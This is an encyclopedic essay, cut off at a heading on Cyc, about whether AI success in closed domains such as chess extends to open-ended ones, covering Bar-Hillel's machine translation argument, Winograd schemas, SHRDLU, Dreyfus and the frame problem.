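# Closed domains and the open world in arguments about how far AI progress extends

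## The argument and its terms

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence (AI) on games since the field began. A game's rules limit its scope, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, so games are better to study first than reality in its full complexity. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's best Go player, in 2017. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much such victories show about AI outside games.

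Chess is a *closed domain*, a task setting whose rules fix in advance the possible states, the permitted actions and the standard of success. Running a shop is an *open-ended domain*, where relevant facts, options or goals can turn up that nobody listed beforehand. People who doubt that AI progress will become general often appeal to this difference and tend to conflate two claims. The *extrapolation objection* is that success in closed domains does not show that AI will succeed in open-ended ones. The *encoding objection* is that machines cannot handle reality because nobody can give them a complete written description of it.

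### The two objections

The extrapolation objection, in its weak form, runs like this:

1. The clearest successes of AI have come in closed domains.
2. Most of what a general AI would have to do lies in open-ended domains.
3. The two kinds of domain differ in ways that affect whether a method works.
4. Therefore success in closed domains is only limited evidence that success in open-ended ones will follow.

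The strong form of the argument concludes that success in closed domains is no evidence about performance in open-ended ones. This conclusion requires a stronger third premise, that nothing that produces success in a closed domain carries over to an open-ended one.

Premise 1 is a claim about the historical record, so it can go out of date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, gave a version of the weak form in *Deep Learning* (2018). He argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on data, should work best in very stable worlds such as Go and less well in politics or economics, which keep changing. One of his examples was Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels from web searches. It did well at first, then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski made the case from inside game research in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as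 AGI testbeds* (2024). Programs had mastered chess, Go, poker and Atari video games, but in their view general intelligence was still nowhere near. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the hope they were giving up the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of taking an early success for the start of a continuous road to the goal.

The strong form is much harder to defend. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Take the hypothesis that some learning method could eventually run a business. Such a method could probably also win at a board game, while many methods that could never run a business would lose, so a win makes the hypothesis at least a little more likely. How much more likely depends on how specialised the winner is. A program that engineers tuned for chess alone could win whether or not its methods had any wider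 use, so its win is almost no evidence. The decision analyst Sam Savage uses an everyday comparison in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). Someone who wants to build an airliner does better to start from a paper aeroplane, because it flies, than from a good-looking model made of plastic blocks.

Even the weak form is not in itself a reason for pessimism. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, usually measures accuracy on narrow problems in a closed setting, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that such a score can understate real-world ability as easily as overstate it.

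The encoding objection has a different structure:

1. A machine can act only on an encoding of its surroundings, that is, on facts, rules or numerical parameters that programmers, training or sensors have put into it.
2. In an open-ended domain, something relevant can always turn up that a given encoding leaves out.
3. Therefore no encoding of an open-ended domain is complete.
4. Coping with a domain requires a complete encoding of it.
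5. Therefore no machine can cope with an open-ended domain.

The weak form stops at step 3, and most AI researchers could accept it. The strong form goes on to step 5, which depends on step 4. People also lack a complete description of the world, yet they can run shops, so a defender of step 4 has to name something that lets people cope with the gaps and that no machine could have. An opponent has to point to a machine that copes with something its makers left out.

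A person can accept one objection and reject the other without contradiction. Someone may think chess proved very little and still expect machines to run shops one day. A machine that ran a shop well for years would refute the strong encoding objection, but chess results might still have been a poor guide to whether that would happen.

### Where the distinction comes from

Economists and statisticians drew the line between closed and open situations before AI existed as a field. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, as with dice, and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. He wanted to explain why profit exists. Competition tends to push the price of goods down to their cost, and measurable risk does not stop this, because a business can plan for it. Knight concluded that profit beyond the ordinary return on labour, land and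 capital must come from uncertainty.

Knight thought simplified models could still be useful. He observed that the laws of mechanics describe idealised conditions that never occur, but engineers use them successfully because they know how to correct for what the laws omit. Economists need to make much larger corrections and know less about how to make them. The extrapolation objection can sensibly be tested the same way, because a closed case is informative about an open one to the extent that someone knows what to correct for.

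The statistician Leonard Savage built the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty in 1954. The decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and the available acts, and works out the consequence *f(s)* of each act *f* in each state *s*. She gives every state a probability *P(s)* and every consequence a value *U*, then picks the act with the highest expected value, the sum of *P(s)* × *U(f(s))* over all the states. Savage confined this procedure to what he called small worlds, which he explained with two proverbs. *Making decisions in large worlds*, a paper by the economist Ken Binmore, describes a small world as one where it is always feasible to "look before you leap". In a large world, people cannot cross some bridges until they come to them.

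*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) explains the reason for the restriction. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. To make them consistent, she has to imagine every piece of information she might later receive, make a snap judgement about each, and revise the judgements until no two conflict. Nobody can do this for a world whose possible surprises can't be listed. Savage also had no rule for choosing which small world to carve out of the large one, and left that to judgement and experience. The biologist Johannes Jaeger has since used Savage's distinction to argue that no algorithm can handle an open world.

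Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, while Savage wrote that nobody could plan even a game of chess or a picnic by looking before every leap. Both are right in different senses, because the rules of chess determine every possible position, but there are far too many positions for anyone to survey. No chess program has ever worked from a complete list of positions. A program generates positions from the rules and judges most of them without following every line to the end. Coping without a full survey was therefore part of the achievement even in a closed domain.

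The best-known name for the complaint about games is the ludic fallacy (from the Latin for "game"), which Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader, coined in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Sam Savage quotes the book's definition, "the misuse of games to model real-life situations". In a draft of the chapter, *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, Taleb tells two characters that a fair coin has just come up heads 99 times in a row and asks them the chance of tails on the next throw. Dr. John, an engineer, says one half, while Fat Tony, a street-smart dealer, says no more than 1% because he thinks the coin must be loaded.

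Tony gets his answer by considering a possibility that the question ruled out, that the coin is loaded. Someone calculating the probability can reach the same answer by including a loaded coin among the possibilities. A fair coin lands heads 99 times in a row with a probability of about 1.6 in 10³⁰, so even a person who began by giving a two-headed coin a one-in-a-million chance would end up almost certain that the coin had two heads. If the calculation leaves out loaded coins, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at one half, however many heads come up.

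Taleb's other example is a Las Vegas casino that spent heavily on gambling theory and on surveillance against cheats, but whose largest losses had other causes. A tiger maimed the star of its main show, and an employee hid tax forms under his desk for years instead of filing them. The example supports the weak encoding objection well but the strong one less well, since the casino paid a large fine, kept its licence and stayed in business. Taleb also thinks Knight's distinction between computable risk and uncertainty does not go far enough, because computable risks hardly occur outside the laboratory and the casino.

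Computer scientists met the same problem in databases. The logician Raymond Reiter named and formally defined the *closed-world assumption* in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published 1978). If someone asks an airline's database of flights whether Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, and no entry matches, the answer under the closed-world assumption is no, because the program treats any positive statement it cannot prove from the database as false. Under the open-world assumption the answer is "unknown", because a missing entry does not show that the connection doesn't exist. The closed-world assumption is convenient because the airline doesn't have to enter all the pairs of cities that flight 103 does not connect, which far outnumber the pairs it does.

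The convenience depends on Reiter's condition that "there are no gaps in our knowledge." If the timetable is missing a page, the program will conclude that real flights do not exist. The rule can even produce contradictions. Suppose a database records that a parcel is in Boston or in Vancouver, without recording which. The program can prove neither location, so it concludes that the parcel is in neither city, which contradicts the database entry. Reiter proved that the rule produces no contradictions in consistent databases without such either-or entries.

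Reiter (1981) later divided closure into three assumptions in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*: that the individuals in the database are the only ones there are, that different names refer to different things, and that unlisted facts are false. A database can satisfy one of these and violate another.

### What "closed" covers

"Closed" needs the same treatment when it describes a task. It combines at least seven properties, and playing chess differs from running a shop on all of them.

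| Property | Chess | Running a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Listed states: a list, or rules that generate one, covers every situation that can arise | Yes, though the list is too long to write out | No; a burst pipe or a new rival need not be on anyone's list |
| Known rules: the effect of each action is known beforehand | Yes | In part; the owner has to find out how customers react to a price |
| Full information: the decision-maker can see everything relevant | Yes | No; rivals' plans and customers' wishes stay hidden |
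| Fixed goal: the standard of success is settled and stays put | Yes, checkmate | No; this month's profit can conflict with reputation, and the owner can change her mind |
| Cheap checking: a computer can mark the result right or wrong quickly | Yes, for the result of a game | In part; takings are easy to count, but a bad decision may take months to show |
| A simulator: a program reproduces the domain well enough for cheap practice | Yes, and an almost perfect one | Only crude ones |
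| A world that does not change | Yes; the rules are the same tomorrow | No; prices, tastes and laws shift while the owner decides |

Textbooks make similar comparisons. A lecture slide from the National University of Singapore, *Environment types*, compares chess with taxi driving and marks driving as neither fully observable, deterministic, static, nor discrete (made up of separate steps). It marks chess as static without a clock but only "semi" static with one, because time runs while the player thinks.

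An ordinary task can have some of these properties without the others. The blogger Alex gives several examples in reading notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. A player of solitaire knows all the rules but cannot see all the cards. A player of a new video game may see the whole map without knowing what the buttons do. A personal assistant may start without knowing its goal and have to learn what its owner wants before it can do anything well.

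Researchers can also remove properties from a game. Samothrakis and colleagues propose games in which the rules, the rewards and the available moves can all change without warning. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop halfway through a game of chess. The board is still there and checking a result still takes little effort, but the rules are no longer known in advance and the game's world no longer stays fixed. In their proposed test, a program trained on chess would first play chess variants and then poker or backgammon, with perhaps five to ten demonstration games to learn from.

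Open-ended work also has closed parts. In Sam Savage's comparison of arithmetic with accounting, an accountant must know that one and one make two but must also watch for fraud. A shop's till and stock count are largely closed, and a machine may take them over long before it can judge whether to open a second branch.

The seven properties bear on different objections. The encoding objection concerns unlisted states and unknown rules. A simulator and quick checking matter mainly for extrapolation, because they let a program practise millions of times and learn from every result. A method that succeeded through such practice may stall where both practising and judging the results are slow.

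### How the knowledge gets in

How a program gets its encoding also matters. *Hand-written knowledge* consists of facts and rules that programmers enter explicitly, as in Reiter's flight database. A *learned model* is a system whose behaviour comes from parameters, often millions of numbers, that a training procedure fits to data or experience.

*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) contrasts two game programs. Deep Blue scored a chess position by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and chess experts and IBM engineers adjusted thousands of these parameters by hand. For AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a network on records of online Go games without specifying what makes a move good. It used maximum likelihood, a method that adjusts the parameters until the moves the human players chose are as probable as possible under the model.

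Both programs run on encodings, so step 1 of the encoding objection applies to both, but they fail in different ways. A hand-written system has no entry for a case its authors did not foresee, so it either stops or, under the closed-world assumption, answers no. A learned model produces some output for almost any input of the right form, even if its training contained nothing similar. When that output is good on cases not in the training data, the model *generalises*.

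Generalisation is easiest when the new cases resemble the old ones. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use, and Google Flu Trends is a plausible example. Samothrakis and colleagues showed the effect in a small numerical test. They fitted a model built from decision trees and a small neural network, both common kinds of model, to points along a simple pattern with a stretch left out. The mean squared error was about 0.01 for both models on new points from the stretches they were fitted to. It rose to 0.42 for the trees and 0.29 for the network in the gap, although a person would arguably fill in the pattern at a glance.

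The result illustrates the weak extrapolation objection, since the failure in the gap did not show at the familiar test points. It does not support the strong encoding objection. The same paper notes that symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit the points, would have succeeded here, although the search becomes unmanageable as the number of inputs grows. Two small models and one pattern are also little evidence about systems with far broader training.

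Breadth of training matters because what counts as a shift depends on what a system has already encountered. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, starts from the premise that the real world contains too many scenarios for anyone to design by hand. It therefore proposes generating new challenges continually during training, and it reports that systems trained on such variety generalise better to unfamiliar tasks and to unfamiliar partners or opponents. The problem is harder when a new situation calls for concepts the learner lacks. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) approaches this case with learning procedures that stay open to new concepts. Such a learner's encoding is always incomplete, but the learner can extend it when something unlisted turns up. Step 4 of the encoding objection has to exclude this possibility.

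## Machine translation and the sentence "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, used machine translation to make an early version of the encoding objection in 1960. He had begun working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951, and a year later he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half their time on it. By the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time, and some of them expected a working system soon. Bar-Hillel visited most of the American groups for his survey that year, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), and concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

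Bar-Hillel used "high quality" to mean the standard of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. For any proposed program, he offered to find or make up Russian sentences that it would turn into gibberish or, worse, into a sensible but wrong translation.

### Bar-Hillel's argument

Bar-Hillel's argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, Little John has been looking for his toy box and is very happy to find it. The sentence to translate is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to choose because other languages rarely use one word for both. Any reader with good English picks the playpen at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could make a computer do so.

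Bar-Hillel explained that the reader chooses the correct meaning of "pen" because she knows that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The story doesn't mention these sizes, and no translation program or dictionary of the time contained them.

The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, suggested that a computer could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Linking related words is not enough either. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly, but it will wrongly choose the writing tool again for "The inkstand was in the pen".

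Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them in the right circumstances.

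His argument has four steps:

1. To translate some simple sentences correctly, a translator needs knowledge about the world, such as the relative sizes of boxes and pens.
2. A machine has such knowledge only if people enter it explicitly, as facts or as rules for inferring facts.
3. There is no end to the facts that such sentences can require, and nobody knows how to write rules that would supply them.
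4. Therefore some simple sentences will always defeat the machine.

The argument depends on step 2, because if a machine can pick up knowledge that nobody entered, step 3 limits only what programmers can write. Bar-Hillel came close to seeing this when he wrote elsewhere in the survey that machines unable to learn, in a sophisticated sense of the word, would never consistently translate well. That leaves open what machines that do learn might achieve, but he makes no exception for them in the appendix.

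Bar-Hillel also objected to extrapolating from partial success. A program might cut the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty and still leave the four hardest words unresolved, with three possible translations each (3⁴ = 81). The reduction therefore makes the work look closer to finished than it is. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times as much effort as the rest, and a few per cent never to be achieved.

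### How predicting words can settle the meaning

Some researchers tried to write the encyclopaedia, most ambitiously in the Cyc project, but machine translation improved through other methods. From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM used large collections of human translations to estimate how likely each translation of a word was, although Bar-Hillel had warned against expecting much from statistics. Neural networks replaced this approach in the mid-2010s, and the strongest translation systems are now large language models, networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text.

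The idea behind this predates Bar-Hillel's argument. *Intelligence is not Artificial* recounts that the linguist Zellig Harris pointed out in 1954 that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. To see how that can settle the meaning of "pen", suppose a model reads 300 sentences of the form "The X was in the …" and has to predict the last word, which is always "garage" or "bottle".

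| X | "garage" | "bottle" | Learned number *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 98 | 2 | 3.9 |
| box | 95 | 5 | 2.9 |
| ink | 5 | 95 | −2.9 |

The model gives each X a number *u* and predicts "garage" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). Each *u* starts at zero, so the probability is at first one half for every X. After each sentence, the training procedure changes *u* slightly to make the word that came next more probable. The number for "box" rises when that word is "garage" and falls when it is "bottle". It settles where the predictions match the frequencies, at the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9.

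The model is then trained on two human translations. In "The dog was in the pen" the translator chose the word for an enclosure, and in "The ink was in the pen" the word for a writing tool. The model predicts the enclosure with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*bu*)), where *b* is a new parameter that all the X share. Since *u* is positive for the dog and negative for the ink, both examples increase *b* from zero. If training stops when *b* reaches 1, the model gives the enclosure a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2.9)), or about 95%, in "The box was in the pen".

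The model's training sentences never mention a box in a pen or state how big anything is. The model treats the box like the dog because both appear in garages in those sentences and hardly ever in bottles. The number *u* works as a rough measure of size, although it could equally be separating solids from liquids. In that case the model would make mistakes with small solid objects, such as a spring inside a ballpoint pen. More varied text, with coins in bottles and water in swimming pools, would push a model with more numbers per word to represent size separately from whether something is solid or liquid. Language models use thousands of numbers for each word and adjust them according to the other words and their order, so they can also distinguish Bar-Hillel's two inkstand sentences.

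Bar-Hillel was right, against Weaver, that the words around "pen" do not contain enough information to determine its meaning. The model gets the rest from other sentences in its training data, whose effects remain in its parameters. Bar-Hillel's point about the eight chairs loses its force because a finite set of parameters can produce answers about endlessly many sentences that nobody listed. Whether a network that does this has anything like a model of the room is a separate question, which researchers study by examining the insides of networks.

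### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a harder test of the same kind in 2010, and published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. The test uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change switches what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [small/large]." "It" refers to the suitcase if the last word is "small" and to the trophy if the last word is "large." The test includes one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a fixed rule such as always picking the nearest noun scores 50% on average, while people score about 95%.

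*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues, recounts the history of the test. The test's only contest, held in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun problems from existing texts. Six programs entered, and the best, a neural network, scored 58%. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge that their makers had supplied for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Bar-Hillel had predicted this in 1960, when he wrote that the futility of an ad hoc fix would show itself "in the next example".

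Language models then improved quickly. In 2018, a system scored 57.1% on the original schemas, the first result that *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) counts as better than chance. The best score was 72.5% in May 2019. That November, RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on similar problems, raised it to 90.1%.

Critics doubted that the scores showed common sense. One group found that simple word association could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word association favors the roof because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. But these sentences can't account for the 90.1% score, since a program that got all 37 right would still need about 89% on the others to reach it. *Back to Square One* (2021) is a more serious challenge. As Kocijan and colleagues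 report, it attributes the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and leakage from the huge training texts. The models' scores dropped significantly after corrections for these problems.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had not been an adequate test of common sense. A model that handles the trophy sentence may still be unable to plan how to pack a suitcase. They also thought they had been wrong to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. Their conclusions support the weak extrapolation objection, because success on a narrow, easily marked test was weak evidence of the broad ability the test was meant to measure.

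It does not rescue Bar-Hillel's argument. If the models learned from text how sizes work, step 2 is false, because nobody entered that knowledge. If they found the answers through subtler word patterns, step 1 is false for those sentences, because choosing correctly did not require knowledge of sizes. His conclusion could still hold if the patterns stopped working on harder material, so translation itself is the better test.

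### How well machines translate now

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main yearly comparison. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 round in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They selected texts for difficulty where they had enough to choose from, and used whole documents instead of single sentences. People then marked the errors in the translations. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of these it matched or beat the professional human translation. Human translations were available for 15 pairs and were in the top group for six. According to *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), dedicated translation engines such as Google Translate and DeepL finished behind the leading language models.

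Machines have met Bar-Hillel's standard for many widely used languages. None of these systems has a complete description of what texts can mention, so step 4 of the encoding objection, that coping requires a complete encoding, is false for this task. But translating is easier than running a shop in other ways, because the text stays the same while the translator works and she does not have to act on it.

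Bar-Hillel was even more pessimistic about fiction. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up hope of an acceptable machine translation of a real work of literature. In the 2025 comparison, literary texts scored highest. The English text was two chapters of an amateur story, about 5,000 words each, so the systems had to translate long passages. But the organisers had not selected the fiction for difficulty, and scores based on counting errors can miss an author's voice. Speech scored lowest, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes.

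Results for smaller languages vary more. The human translation into Icelandic scored 87.5 out of 100, and the best machine translation scored 77.6. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Kocmi and colleagues judged the machine output largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. The best system scored 9.8, but the human translation scored only 9.6 and the annotators agreed little with one another, so the Maasai scores are very unreliable.

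By late 2026 the leading models did far better on many languages with little training text. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent tested translation between English and 64 such languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 95 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 94. Tencent's model rose from 68 to 93 in one generation, after the company extended the model's coverage from 38 languages to 102.

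AI judges gave these scores by comparing each translation with a reference translation, and both the judges and the references can mislead. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, checked four languages in a closely related test set and found that many of its reference translations fell below the claimed quality. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used automatic scores to choose the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh.

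Bar-Hillel's practical advice has held up better than his proof. He feared that smooth machine output would hide its errors, and he wanted a human post-editor to correct it. Tencent found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, and its new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43%. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked translations in 21 language pairs. Machine output corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may rank polished text higher regardless of accuracy, but the result fits Bar-Hillel's advice.

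People have also looked for sentences that machines mistranslate, as Bar-Hillel offered to do. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects texts, images, audio and video that leading translation models get wrong, because models already score close to the maximum on the standard tests. Other people review each example, and hand-written rules define what counts as a failure. In 1960 Bar-Hillel thought that anyone could find a failing sentence within a week of seeing the details of one much-praised program. Experts can still find such sentences, but a translator can fail on some of them and still be as good as the average professional.

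## Toy worlds and hand-written common sense

Bar-Hillel thought that nobody could write the encyclopaedia a translating machine would need. Around 1970, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to show how one might be started, using worlds small enough to describe in full. The best-known result was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate. It took typed instructions in ordinary English and, in a simulation, controlled an arm above a table of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box.

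Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the laboratory, included a long conversation with SHRDLU in MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, an application to the US Defense Department's research agency. The operator first asked for a big red block, and the arm picked one up. The operator then told it to grasp "the pyramid", and the program replied that it did not understand the phrase, because there were several pyramids. It counted four blocks outside the box. When the operator asked why it had picked up a green pyramid earlier, it answered "to get rid of it". When the operator kept asking why, it answered that it had been clearing a red cube to stack it, and finally "because you asked me to".

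Winograd's thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), describes a detailed model of what a simple robot with one hand and one eye needs to know. SHRDLU turned each sentence into a goal and then deduced the steps towards it. To put a block down, for example, it first had to find or clear a large enough space. It recorded its goals, so it could answer each "why" by giving the goal one step up in the record. The count of four blocks relied on Reiter's closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the database does not exist, which was safe here because Winograd had made the world himself.

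The operator could also teach SHRDLU words. SHRDLU did not know "steeple", so the operator defined one as a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, and the arm built one. The definition worked because it used only concepts SHRDLU already had. The program could not discuss how the faces and edges of a block are related, since Winograd had given it no concepts for that. Minsky and Papert warned that the conversation used most of the program's vocabulary and would go less well if the operator changed the subject.

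### Why toy worlds were supposed to grow

Minsky and Papert called such simplified models "micro-worlds" and admitted that almost every statement about them would be false of the real world. They defended micro-worlds with an example from engineering. An engineer studying a machine first pretends that its parts are perfectly rigid and free of friction. Her equations then give an absurd result, infinite resistance at one frequency, which she recognises as the sign of a resonance nearby. She adds damping to the model and studies that range of frequencies more closely. Knight had defended idealised mechanics in much the same way, arguing that engineers know what to correct for.

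The two men wanted to build many micro-worlds and learn how to join them. One test was a children's story in which Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. To follow it, a program needs a small theory of bargaining and must recognize that Janet is trying to fool Bill. The list of concepts behind even this scene, from owning and eating to moods and plans, seemed endless at first. "But it is not endless. It is only large", they wrote. They were convinced that the equivalent of less than a million statements could orient a powerful intelligence in the real world. Past some threshold, the machine would learn the rest by reading, arguing and experimenting.

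This claim directly contradicted Bar-Hillel, who had called the number of facts infinite, and somebody could test it by writing the statements down.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus had attacked this kind of optimism before SHRDLU existed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) criticized two AI researchers' definition of progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He replied that the first man to climb a tree could, by that definition, claim progress toward flight to the moon. Climbing brings the man nearer to the moon, but the method stops working at the top of the tree.

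*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" and Dreyfus's brother Stuart with a version of the joke about a monkey. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) states the mistake more exactly: "First step thinking has the idea of a successful last step built in."

In 1965 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas: rote association, everyday activity without fixed rules, simple formal systems such as logic, and complex formal systems such as chess. Programs had succeeded in the first and third, and he thought researchers were wrong to expect the same in the other two. Good chess players, he argued, notice a promising part of the board before they count out moves, and nobody had found rules for doing this. Papert answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus treated his own inability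 to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed.

Papert was right about chess, as Deep Blue's victory showed. The first-step fallacy is a real error, but naming it does not help anyone distinguish early progress that can lead to the goal from early progress that cannot. Making that distinction requires explaining what obstacles lie ahead.

Dreyfus and his brother argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that joining micro-worlds together would not produce the everyday world. Physicists can study a simple system in isolation and later combine it with others, because the same laws apply to all of them. The brothers thought the worlds of business and the theatre were different, because each makes sense only against a background of human concerns that people already share. Someone who understands buying a theatre ticket already understands wanting, promising and being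 late. SHRDLU's blocks belong to nobody and serve no purpose. Joining the blocks world to a ticket-selling world would not supply the shared background, because the programmers had left it out of both.

Rules about everyday life also have exceptions that depend on this background. One example is the rule that a child who already has a toy will not want another like it as a present. In a lecture, Dreyfus (1998) pointed out that such a rule fails for marbles and cookies, and that these exceptions have their own exceptions, because a child who has too many marbles may not want more.

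The Dreyfus brothers suspected that common sense is mostly skill. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them without any theory of liquids. If so, programmers will fail to write common sense down, but a machine might still learn it from many cases. The brothers granted that neural networks, unlike SHRDLU, did not require every domain to have a theory. Winograd came to share much of their criticism. By 1988 he had lost faith in AI and was teaching Martin Heidegger's philosophy to computer science students at Stanford.

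### The frame problem

Programmers had trouble with even a small, fully described world once things in it could change. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* recounts how John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in 1969. They wrote *result(p, a, s)* for the situation that follows when person *p* performs action *a* in situation *s*. A program could then plan by proving that some series of actions would lead to a situation in which its goal was true.

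Suppose a man with a telephone wants to talk to a friend. He looks up her number and dials it. A program has rules for what looking up and dialling achieve, yet it cannot prove that the plan works, because nothing in those rules implies that he still has the telephone after opening the book. Someone has to add a statement such as:

*has(p, telephone, s) → has(p, telephone, result(p, look-up, s))*

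Programmers have to add another statement that looking up the number doesn't make the friend leave home. With *m* actions and *n* facts that can change, they may need *m* × *n* such statements. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is 100,000 statements, nearly all too obvious for a person to think of.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing only what each action changes and assuming everything else stays the same. Making this precise in logic took about two decades. Reiter's 1991 version uses one statement per fact: the fact is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. For 50 facts, that means 50 statements instead of 500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this technical problem "more-or-less solved".

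Reiter's solution needs a complete list of the ways an action can change each fact. That is another closed-world assumption, and it is reasonable for blocks but not for the telephone plan. The page with the number could be missing, someone could have inked the number out, the friend could have fallen ill, or the telephone system could be out of order. A programmer can write an exception for each of these but cannot list every way the plan might fail.

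### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers came to use the term "frame problem" more broadly. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a nonmagical system can respond to what is relevant in its context.

Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), illustrates the frame problem with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The bomb is also on the wagon, and although the robot has this information, it fails to infer that the bomb will come out too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans. In the passage quoted in stevereads' *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), the bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from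 irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off again.

*Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fodor also attacked the presumption that most facts stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Whenever he turns the refrigerator on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so one small action changes an enormous number of facts. The presumption therefore works only if someone chooses sensibly which facts to include, and programmers had always made that choice themselves. Defenders of the technical work replied that slight variations on standard AI methods would solve such puzzles, which only superficially resembled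 their own.

In the 1970s, Minsky proposed storing facts in "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, with the usual details filled in. Dreyfus objected that the program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and a further one to recognise when to use that frame. This regress is a serious problem if frames are the only means of recognition, but it stops if something else, such as a trained network, can recognise the party. Supporters of "relevance realization" hold that living things pick out what matters in a way that no algorithm can.

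### Cyc

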